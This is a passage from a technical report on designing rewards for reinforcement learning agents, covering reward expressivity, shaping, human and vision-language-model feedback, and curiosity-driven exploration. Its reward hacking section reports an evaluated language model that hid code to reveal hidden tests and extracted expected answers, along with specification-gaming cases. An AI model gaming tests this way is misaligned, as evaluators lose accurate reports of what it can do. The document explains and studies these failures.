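Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that receives only a total reward can't determine how much came from speed and how much from care. If it receives the two separately, it can learn about both at once and adapt almost immediately when the designer's priorities change. Children switch goals many times in an afternoon, so an agent that had to relearn everything after each switch would be a poor substitute for a child.

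Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on a single numerical reward might develop separate internal rewards, much as evolution produced hunger and thirst. They think it more practical for engineers to build those separate rewards in from the start. That is a good reason to design agents with several rewards, but it leaves open whether a single one could be enough in principle.

### When a reward exists for a goal

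The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed, is a claim about what one number can express. In its usual form, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest step is a *Markov* reward, the standard kind in RL. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward (with a discount factor that may vary from step to step) matches the preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

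- *Completeness.* For any two options, the person with the goal prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
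- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step t before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four come from economics, where von Neumann and Morgenstern used them to show that such preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some *utility* u, a number for each history. With the fifth, the utility breaks down step by step:

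u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here h is the history that follows step t, and r(t) is the reward for t. This is the return introduced at the start of the report, except that the discount factor can change.

Ordinary instructions can break these conditions. Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean as many racks a day as possible while breaking no more than one plate a day on average. Fast mode cleans 10 racks and breaks 1.5 plates, and normal mode cleans 6 and breaks 0.5, so she prefers normal mode. Now suppose a coin flip each morning chooses between one of these modes and a careful mode that cleans 2 racks and breaks nothing. Mixing normal with careful gives an average of 4 racks and 0.25 broken plates. Mixing fast with careful gives 6 racks and 0.75 broken plates, which is within the limit, so she prefers the mix with fast mode. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues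 construct a similar one to show why a single reward can't always replace a goal with a constraint.

A designer who ranks a child's safety above any number of clean plates violates continuity, which requires her to accept some small enough chance of injury in return for a clean kitchen. Vamplew and colleagues use this kind of strict ranking as an example of something a single number can't represent. But a robot that followed the ranking literally couldn't move whenever moving added any risk to the child, and probably few designers want that.

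The theorem translates existing preferences into a reward, but it doesn't explain how a child comes to want, for example, to cross the room without touching the floor.

### Two tables and four rules

The fifth condition fails in some very simple tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. In a kitchen version, a robot starts at table A and goes back and forth between tables A and B, putting down a cup on the left or the right at each visit. The designer wants it to use opposite sides at the two tables, and is equally happy with left at A and right at B or the reverse.

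Suppose the state is just the table where the robot is standing. If "left then right" is optimal from every state, left is an optimal action at A. If "right then left" is also optimal, left is an optimal action at B too. A robot that takes an optimal action at each table can then go left both times, so "left then left" is also optimal, and by the same reasoning, so is "right then right".

We can check this with arithmetic. Let the reward be a for left at A, b for right at A, c for left at B and d for right at B. One round trip then earns:

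- left then right: a + γd
- right then left: b + γc
- left then left: a + γc
- right then right: b + γd

Every later round repeats the first, so comparing one round is enough. In that round, the two acceptable rules together earn a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable rule earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair's total would be larger. The totals are always equal, so no choice of a, b, c and d can rank both acceptable rules above both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable rules are allowed to earn different amounts.

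In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the problem is that the choice of the first cup reverses the designer's preference about the second. She prefers right at B after left at A, and left at B after right at A. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or cancel a preference, but it can't reverse one.

Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the state is only the agent's position. A child might invent a similar rule for crossing a room. The researchers also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

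### What memory adds and what it costs

The robot with the cups only needs to remember where it put the last one. Suppose the state is the table together with the side of the previous cup, and the reward is 0 for the first cup, then 1 whenever a new cup goes on the other side and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable rules earn 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both unacceptable ones earn 0. Any other behaviour earns less than 9 because it repeats a side at some point. The reward is still Markov because everything it depends on is now part of the state. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) addresses this kind of repair, and Bowling and colleagues describe it as a simple way of constructing new states.

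Memory also helps with some goals that involve risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. An agent that has forgotten the first number can't do this. Pitis similarly concludes in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* that, under a few plausible conditions on rational choice, an agent with several objectives needs rewards that depend on the past.

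In principle, a designer could let the reward depend on the whole history. If her preferences satisfy the first four conditions, the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings, u(history with the step) − u(history before it). But this requires a complete memory of the history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward.

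Even a short memory can greatly increase the number of values an agent has to learn if it records everything. With only the table in its state, the cup robot has four action values to learn, one for each of two actions at each of two tables. If it also remembers its last ten cups, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible memories at each table, and 4,096 values to learn. A well-chosen summary adds far fewer. For a game of going round a spiral five times, the agent needs to remember only how many laps it has done, rather than every step.

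The designer therefore has to know what is worth remembering. Algorithms can do some of this work. Abel and colleagues provide one that either finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a small, fully known environment or shows that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using it to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, the designer writes the reward as a formula about past events, and an algorithm works out what to add to the state.

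Both methods need someone to specify the task beforehand. The designer may also need to know the environment, since Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Even when a suitable reward exists, it may still be hard to learn from, because rewards for a whole pattern of behaviour tend to be sparse (Christoffersen, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior*).

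These drawbacks are manageable for a robot that puts out cups. They are more serious for an agent that is supposed to make up its own games, because a memory of the last direction is no use for counting laps, and a designer can't list in advance every detail that future games will depend on. An agent could keep a general record of its past and learn what to retain from it, but it would need more experience, and something would still have to score each new game.

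## Choosing and checking a reward for an open-ended task

Minecraft is a video game in which players build with blocks and largely set their own goals. In 2021 and 2022, the BASALT competition asked teams to train agents for four Minecraft tasks that came with no reward function. One task was to build a house in a village. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), which describes one team's entry, gives the official instructions. The house had to match the village's style and stand in an appropriate place, and the agent had to build it without harming the village. The organisers chose such tasks because reward functions for real jobs are often too hard to write down, as *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains. For example, most people can recognise a tidy room, but a designer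 who wants to train a robot to tidy one has to turn that judgement into a number.

### Rewarding success

The simplest reward is 1 for a finished house and 0 for anything else. It lets the agent find a way of building that nobody had thought of, but someone has to decide when a house counts as finished. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) presents nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the BASALT tasks. It counts an attempt as a success if the player ended it deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, and 92% of the house-building attempts pass. This measure is sensible for experienced players hired to build houses, but an agent rewarded on the same basis would learn to end the episode at once.

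A success signal also doesn't measure quality. Another BASALT task was to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. The agent that won in 2022 made waterfalls about as often as human players, but human judges rated it much lower than the players on its choice of location and on the picture.

Success is also a very sparse reward here. People took about six and a half minutes to build a house. At the videos' rate of 20 actions a second, that is about 7,800 keyboard and mouse actions before the first reward. An agent that starts by acting at random would be very unlikely to ever earn it.

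### Rewarding progress

The designer can instead reward the agent for partial progress. In BASALT's introductory task, obtaining a diamond shovel, the agent earned a reward each time it obtained the next resource it needed. This works because the game fixes the list of resources, but there is no fixed list of steps for building a pleasant house. Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring clicks of the right mouse button, which mostly place blocks. People typically made about 180 of these clicks per house, but a pile of 180 blocks would score just as well. The researchers warn against training an agent to maximise such counts because it could easily exploit them.

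Even one small step of a task is hard to describe exactly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. The designer also needed to require that the red block be upright and aligned with the blue one, and such conditions are easy to forget.

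Rewards for progress can also make it pay not to finish. Suppose that an agent in a race can finish in 10 steps, which earns 10 and ends the episode. To guide it, the designer adds an item that pays 1 and keeps reappearing, so that an agent going round in circles can collect it every 3 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

- finishing: 10 × 0.99^10 ≈ 9.0
- circling for ever: 0.99^3 + 0.99^6 + 0.99^9 + … = 0.99^3 / (1 − 0.99^3) ≈ 32.7

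An agent that learns to maximise its return will circle forever. Raising the finishing prize above 36 would change this. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 would also work, since finishing is then worth 3.5 and circling 2.7, but a lower factor makes the agent neglect distant rewards in general. A time limit helps less. With a limit of 30 steps, and if each circuit brings the agent back to the start, its best plan is to circle six times and then finish, which is worth about 13.0.

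In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of partial credit that avoids this problem, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains by entering a state with a high potential and loses by leaving it. In the race, the designer could remove the payment for the item and give its location a potential of 1, with 0 everywhere else. Reaching the item earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Leaving it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which discounting reduces to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The two cancel exactly, so circling is worth 0 and finishing is still worth 9.0. The shaping has to replace the old payment, because adding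 it to a reward that still pays for the item would leave circling as profitable as before.

The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent starts in s₀ and goes on to s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Everything cancels in this way except the first term:

F(s₀, s₁) + γ·F(s₁, s₂) + γ²·F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

This holds if the final state has a potential of 0, or if the path never ends and the potentials stay within some limit. Every plan from the same starting point therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.)

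Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 at its goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle earns more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without the bonus. In a similar case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

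The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The designer doesn't know these values but can often estimate them. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crosses a grid on which 80% of its moves go as intended, and dividing the remaining distance by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of moves left. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's value estimates at the potentials. So the designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess, which the agent can correct through experience.

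For the house, the potential could rise as the agent completes the floor, the walls and the roof. An agent that knocked down a wall and rebuilt it would then gain nothing. But shaping only preserves the best policy for the task reward, so the house still needs a task reward, and shaping won't correct any mistake in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of RL in robotics have instead relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

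A language model can also write the reward code. Eureka, a system published in 2023, prompted GPT-4 to write several reward functions for a simulated robot task, trained an agent on each, and returned the results to GPT-4 so it could revise the code. This automates much of an engineer's trial and error, and people can read the resulting code. But Eureka compared its versions using a measure of success that people had supplied for each task, and there is no such measure for a pleasant house.

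### Asking people to compare

Krakovna and colleagues observe that judging a result is often easier than specifying it in advance. The BASALT organisers therefore encouraged teams to learn from human feedback. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) adds that, unlike a fixed formula, the feedback can change as people understand the task better.

A common method is to show people two videos and ask which is better. The designer then fits a reward R, usually a neural network, so that it predicts their choices:

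P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the two houses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that judges will split evenly between them. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% will prefer A. Once R fits the answers well, the agent trains on R, and people no longer have to watch every attempt.

Human judges compared the finished agents in the 2022 competition in this way, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores. On the house task, two expert human players scored about 2.3, the winning agent 1.11, the next best 0.04, and an agent acting at random −1.16. The winning team had written scripts for much of the work and used machine learning for the rest. Two other teams tried to learn a reward from human comparisons, and their agents scored −0.31 and −0.36, slightly better than the −0.42 of a baseline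 that only imitated people. These results are weak evidence against learning from comparisons, since each team had at most four days of training and 10 hours of human feedback for all four tasks.

Ten hours is enough for only about 96 comparisons of houses, at the rate the judges worked. They needed 76 hours for 731 comparisons, or about 6 minutes each, though they also answered several more detailed questions and explained their choice in writing. Draws provide little information about what makes a house better, and they made up 80% of the answers in 2021 and between 27% and 44% in 2022, when the organisers recruited judges on a different platform.

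People can also be wrong about what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it looked to the human judges as if it was grasping the object. Comparisons are also only relative, so a judge who sees two ugly houses will pick the less ugly one.

### Asking a vision-language model

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text. A designer can give it a recording of the robot and the instruction "tidy this room", and ask for a score. This is much cheaper than paying people to do the scoring and works for any task that somebody can describe in words, but the scores may be wrong.

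Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, and people checked the correct score for each one. The scale runs from 1 (no progress) to 5 (everything done), with 4 for a result that misses one minor requirement. GPT-5 was wrong by 0.81 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, was wrong by 0.91 and came 11th. If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would be wrong by 1.2, and the two weakest models did worse than that. (A score of 1 is actually the most common in these recordings, so the comparison is rough.)

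The best result, 0.67, came from RoboReward 8B, a model that Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose. Most robot recordings show successes, so they had to create examples of failure. They either cut a video off before the robot had finished or kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model on both progress and comparisons between recordings. It defines progress at each frame as the share of the video that has passed. People therefore don't have to label each frame, but the method counts a robot that pauses halfway as still making progress.

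An average error can hide large differences between settings. GPT-5 was wrong by 0.28 points on recordings from one laboratory and by 1.37 on those from another. Scores can also depend on how the designer words the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 robot recordings and wrote roughly nine versions of each instruction, all with the same meaning. They counted a contradiction when a model scored a recording 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. One model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The table shows five models that appear in both studies. Its contradiction figures are for the hardest kind of rewording, which turns an action into a description of the result or the reverse.

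| Model | Average error in points (Lee and colleagues) | Recordings with a contradiction (Jeung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 11.4% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 55.7% |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The two RoboReward models did best, but they had an advantage because the recordings came from the same collections as their training data. One disagreement among nine wordings is enough for a recording to count as having a contradiction, so a single rewording flips the verdict much less often than a recording is counted. For GPT-5.1, 30% of recordings had a contradiction, but only about 10% of individual rewordings reversed the verdict on the original instruction.

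More accurate scores do seem to produce better robots. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on its scores. They also found that a model that had learned to score progress on a five-point scale gave much better results than one that had learned only to tell success from failure. They then trained a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer, and tested it 20 times on each task:

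| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the differences between RoboReward 8B and the human could be due to chance. The tasks were also short, with at most 70 steps per attempt. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work, so we can't tell from their results how well a VLM would score tidying a room or building a house.

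### Reward hacking

All of these rewards are *proxies*, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* is collecting the specified reward without doing what the designer intended. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. Like the item in the race above, the targets rewarded the agent for coming back and did not penalize it for leaving.

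The boat also shows that a reward can seem adequate until the agent gets better at learning. A weaker learner might never have found the lagoon, and its score would have risen only as it got further round the course. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification matters more as RL algorithms improve, since a better algorithm is more likely to find an unintended solution. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows that little can be guaranteed in advance. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, this is possible only when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy, and such a reward can't guide the agent.

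Rewards from VLMs have the same problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judged whether an agent had completed a nut-assembly task. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 are the only source of reward, they mainly fail by giving high rewards to agents that don't succeed. When the model trained for that study failed, it was more often because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from, a problem that is easier to notice.

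Even an accurate VLM can give most of its rewards to the wrong behaviour. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds in 1 attempt out of 1,000, and a VLM recognises every success but also accepts 2% of failures. In 1,000 attempts it will reward about 21, of which 20 are failures. The VLM is right 98% of the time, but about 95% of its rewards go to failures. If the accepted failures have something in common, such as the gripper blocking the camera, the robot will learn to do that. The VLM will then make mistakes much more often than it did when its accuracy was measured.

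More capable systems still have this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

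| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success rather than failure makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measure of what the model can do. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, since any cheating METR missed counts as success. METR was testing the model, not training it, so the score was not a reward, and the results don't show how the model came to cheat. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions may also affect how often the model cheats.

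### The right reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which matched what the researchers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always brought the same reward as aiming for the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

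The average score can make the mistake look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A program that made random moves to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation look different in the record of rewards. The boat earned a high reward while racing badly, so its designers needed a better reward. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it missed the coin, so the same reward would have exposed the problem as soon as somebody moved the coin. The agent needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But a related experiment, in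 which a mouse looked for cheese in the top right corner of a maze, needed much more variation. The agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

The distinction partly depends on what counts as specifying a task. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in the specification, and on that view the designer of the CoinRun levels also made a mistake. The distinction is still useful because rewriting the reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent. The same thing could happen with the house. If every village in training had wooden houses, an agent with a perfect reward for matching the local style might learn to build in wood, even in a desert village made of sandstone.

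### Four checks

A practitioner can't prove that a reward for a pleasant house is right, but several checks will catch common mistakes. The most direct is to have people judge a sample of episodes and to keep their verdicts out of training. The judges shouldn't know which agent they are watching. Milani and colleagues recommend asking about separate qualities as well as the overall result, and including an agent that acts at random, which should score badly on everything except avoiding harm. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the questions or the judges. This check misses whatever the video doesn't show, and it can miss rare failures: if 50 episodes contain no hacking, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Holding out the sample also doesn't stop judges from mistaking a hovering hand for a grasp.

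The practitioner can also score the agent with a second reward that works in a different way and plays no part in training. If a VLM supplies the main reward for the house, a short program could count how many of the village's original blocks are still in place. A second VLM is a poor choice because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. *SOLE-R1* found that all the models it examined missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects, and gave credit when objects were close together or lined up but the task was not complete. If the practitioner adds the second reward to training after it exposes a problem, the agent can learn to exploit that reward too, and the reward is no longer an independent check.

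The third check is to plot the reward against human judgement throughout training. If both rise, the reward is probably still useful. If the reward keeps rising while human judgement levels off or falls, the agent has probably begun to exploit the reward, and the practitioner can go back to an earlier version. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar measures, including the gap between the reward and a trusted verdict, and the rate of failures that newly earn a reward. The plot needs fresh human verdicts at every stage, which is expensive. Because it shows averages, both lines can rise while a minority of episodes get worse. It also can't reveal errors that the reward and the human judgements share.

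Finally, the practitioner should spend a few minutes watching the episodes with the highest rewards. Training makes those behaviours more common, so a hack is likely to show up there first. Anyone who watched the boat's best runs would have seen it circling in flames. This check misses good houses that received a low reward, so it is worth watching some low-reward episodes too. It also misses goal misgeneralisation, because the CoinRun agent runs straight to the coin in its best training episodes. To find that problem, the practitioner has to change the environment, for example by moving the coin or using a desert village, and can test only the changes they think of.

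## Making an agent explore without a task reward

Unlike the rewards for the Minecraft house, an intrinsic reward doesn't depend on somebody's idea of a good house, so an agent can learn from it before anyone sets it a task. Researchers have proposed many intrinsic rewards, and most of them reward the agent for increasing one of three quantities: entropy, information gain or empowerment.

### Entropy, information gain and empowerment

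*Entropy* measures how widely an agent's visits are spread over the possible states. If p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(s)·log₂ p(s)

Suppose a robot makes a total of eight visits to four spots in a kitchen. If it visits each spot twice, the entropy is 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits, the highest possible for four spots. If it visits the sink five times and each of the other spots once, the entropy is 0.42 + 3 × 0.375 = 1.55 bits.

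*Information gain* is how much an experience adds to what the agent knows about its environment. Cook and colleagues could calculate it exactly for the bead machine, because they could list every hypothesis about which beads worked. Nobody can do that for a whole kitchen, so Lidayan and colleagues count attempts instead. They take the information from trying an action N times in the same state to be ln(1 + N), so the nth try adds

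ln(1 + n) − ln(n)

The first try at a drawer adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10. Ten tries at one drawer add up to 2.4, while one try at each of ten drawers adds up to 6.9. The measure takes little compute, and Lidayan and colleagues note that earlier work found it performed about as well as more complex measures. But it doesn't depend on what happened in each try. A robot that pushes a wall ten times scores the same as one that presses a button ten times while still working out what the button does.

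*Empowerment* measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. For a state s it is

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here H(S′) is the entropy of the next state, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy left once we know which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If a panel has four buttons and each turns on a different light, empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four turn on the same light, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If each button turns on one of the four lights at random, it is 2 − 2 = 0, because the light varies but doesn't depend on which button the agent presses.

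Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment from records of play, but they didn't train an agent to maximise it because doing so at scale requires too much computing power. The main algorithms mostly maximise the other two quantities, usually through an approximation.

### Counting visits

An agent with few enough states can keep a tally and reward itself for rare ones. Its total reward is then

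r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic

where β sets how much the bonus matters. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two common bonuses for the nth visit to a state, 1/n and 1/√n. With 1/√n, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The 1/n version falls faster and comes close to the measure of information gain above, since the tenth visit earns 0.10 under both.

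Counting fails when the agent sees through a camera, because it almost never receives exactly the same picture twice. Every state then has a count of 0 or 1. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues introduced *pseudo-counts* to get round this. They fit a model that gives each picture a probability, and check how much that probability rises after the model has seen the picture once more. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is

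N = ρ·(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose 4 of the last 99 pictures showed an open drawer, and the next one does too. An ordinary tally would raise the probability of an open drawer from 4/99 to 5/100, and from those two probabilities the formula recovers the earlier count of exactly 4. A good model also gives some probability to an unseen picture that resembles familiar ones, so a slightly different view of the drawer gets a count above zero.

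### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Another approach uses a *forward model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next from its current observation and its action. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for this model's mistakes. If s′ is the next observation and ŝ′ is the prediction, the reward is

r_intrinsic = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

which is the squared distance between them. A drawer that the robot has never opened produces a large error. After a few openings the model predicts the contents well, the reward drops, and the robot has more to gain from something else.

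Some prediction errors never shrink, however. Suppose a button turns on a light half the time, at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every press, so the robot keeps earning the squared error, 0.25, as its reward for each press. A television showing static has thousands of pixels that are just as random, and an agent can fixate on them. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

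Randomness in a game's controls can also trap an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Burda and colleagues trained such an agent on a video game that sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. Near a doorway, the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through, so it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. A designer can recognise this failure when the intrinsic reward stays high but the agent has stopped reaching new places.

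One remedy is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) added an *inverse model*, which predicts the action taken between two successive observations. The agent then measures prediction error only on the features that the inverse model uses. Leaves moving outside the window don't help to identify the robot's action, so these features should exclude them. They trained agents on Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as the only reward, and tested others in a 3D game with uncontrollable noise added to the picture.

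This remedy can fail if the robot holds the remote control. Static on the screen is then good evidence that the robot has just pressed the button, so keeping track of the static helps the inverse model infer the robot's action.

*Random network distillation* (RND), introduced by Burda and colleagues, gives the agent something else to predict. It uses two networks. The *target* has fixed random weights and turns each picture into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The *predictor* learns to copy the target's output on the pictures the agent has seen. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. If the target outputs 0.7 for a picture of a closed drawer and the untrained predictor outputs 0.1, the reward is 0.36. Once the predictor has learned to output 0.6, the reward is 0.01.

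The predictor does better on pictures like those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty. The target always gives the same output for the same picture, so the predictor never has to guess a random outcome such as a coin toss. If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible picture, the bonus would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor's error on a digit was high when it had trained on few examples of that digit and fell as the number grew, so ordinary training did not generalise that far.

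RND doesn't remove the problem completely. Each frame of static is new to the predictor, so its error may stay high until it has learned what static looks like in general.

### Rewarding learning progress

An agent can't get better at predicting static, so one that rewards itself for *reducing* its prediction errors should stop seeking it out. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner developed this idea, known as *learning progress*, in 2007, and researchers also use it to choose which goals an agent should practise. Burda and colleagues thought such methods needed too much computation to scale up.

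Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a cheaper version. The agent updates its forward model at regular intervals, and its reward is

r_intrinsic = (expected log error before the last update) − (log error now)

If the robot's prediction error for a drawer falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the reward is ln(0.8) − ln(0.4) = 0.69. The error for the random light stays at 0.25, so the reward is 0. The reward is also 0 for a drawer that the robot can already predict perfectly well.

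To estimate the earlier error, Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict the old forward model's average error, instead of keeping a copy of the old model. They prove that comparing with a single old model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, and that comparing with the average avoids this. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one step to the next.

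The study tested seven intrinsic rewards on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the car visited. In a noisy version of the task, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| What the agent rewards | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
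|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance from the previous state, scaled up where models disagree (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

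Without noise, the inverse-model method did almost as well as the best method, but with noise it did worst, as we would expect when the agent itself can switch the noise on. Noise hurt the learning-progress method least, but that method came fifth without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy runs could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only five runs and the learning-progress results varied widely.

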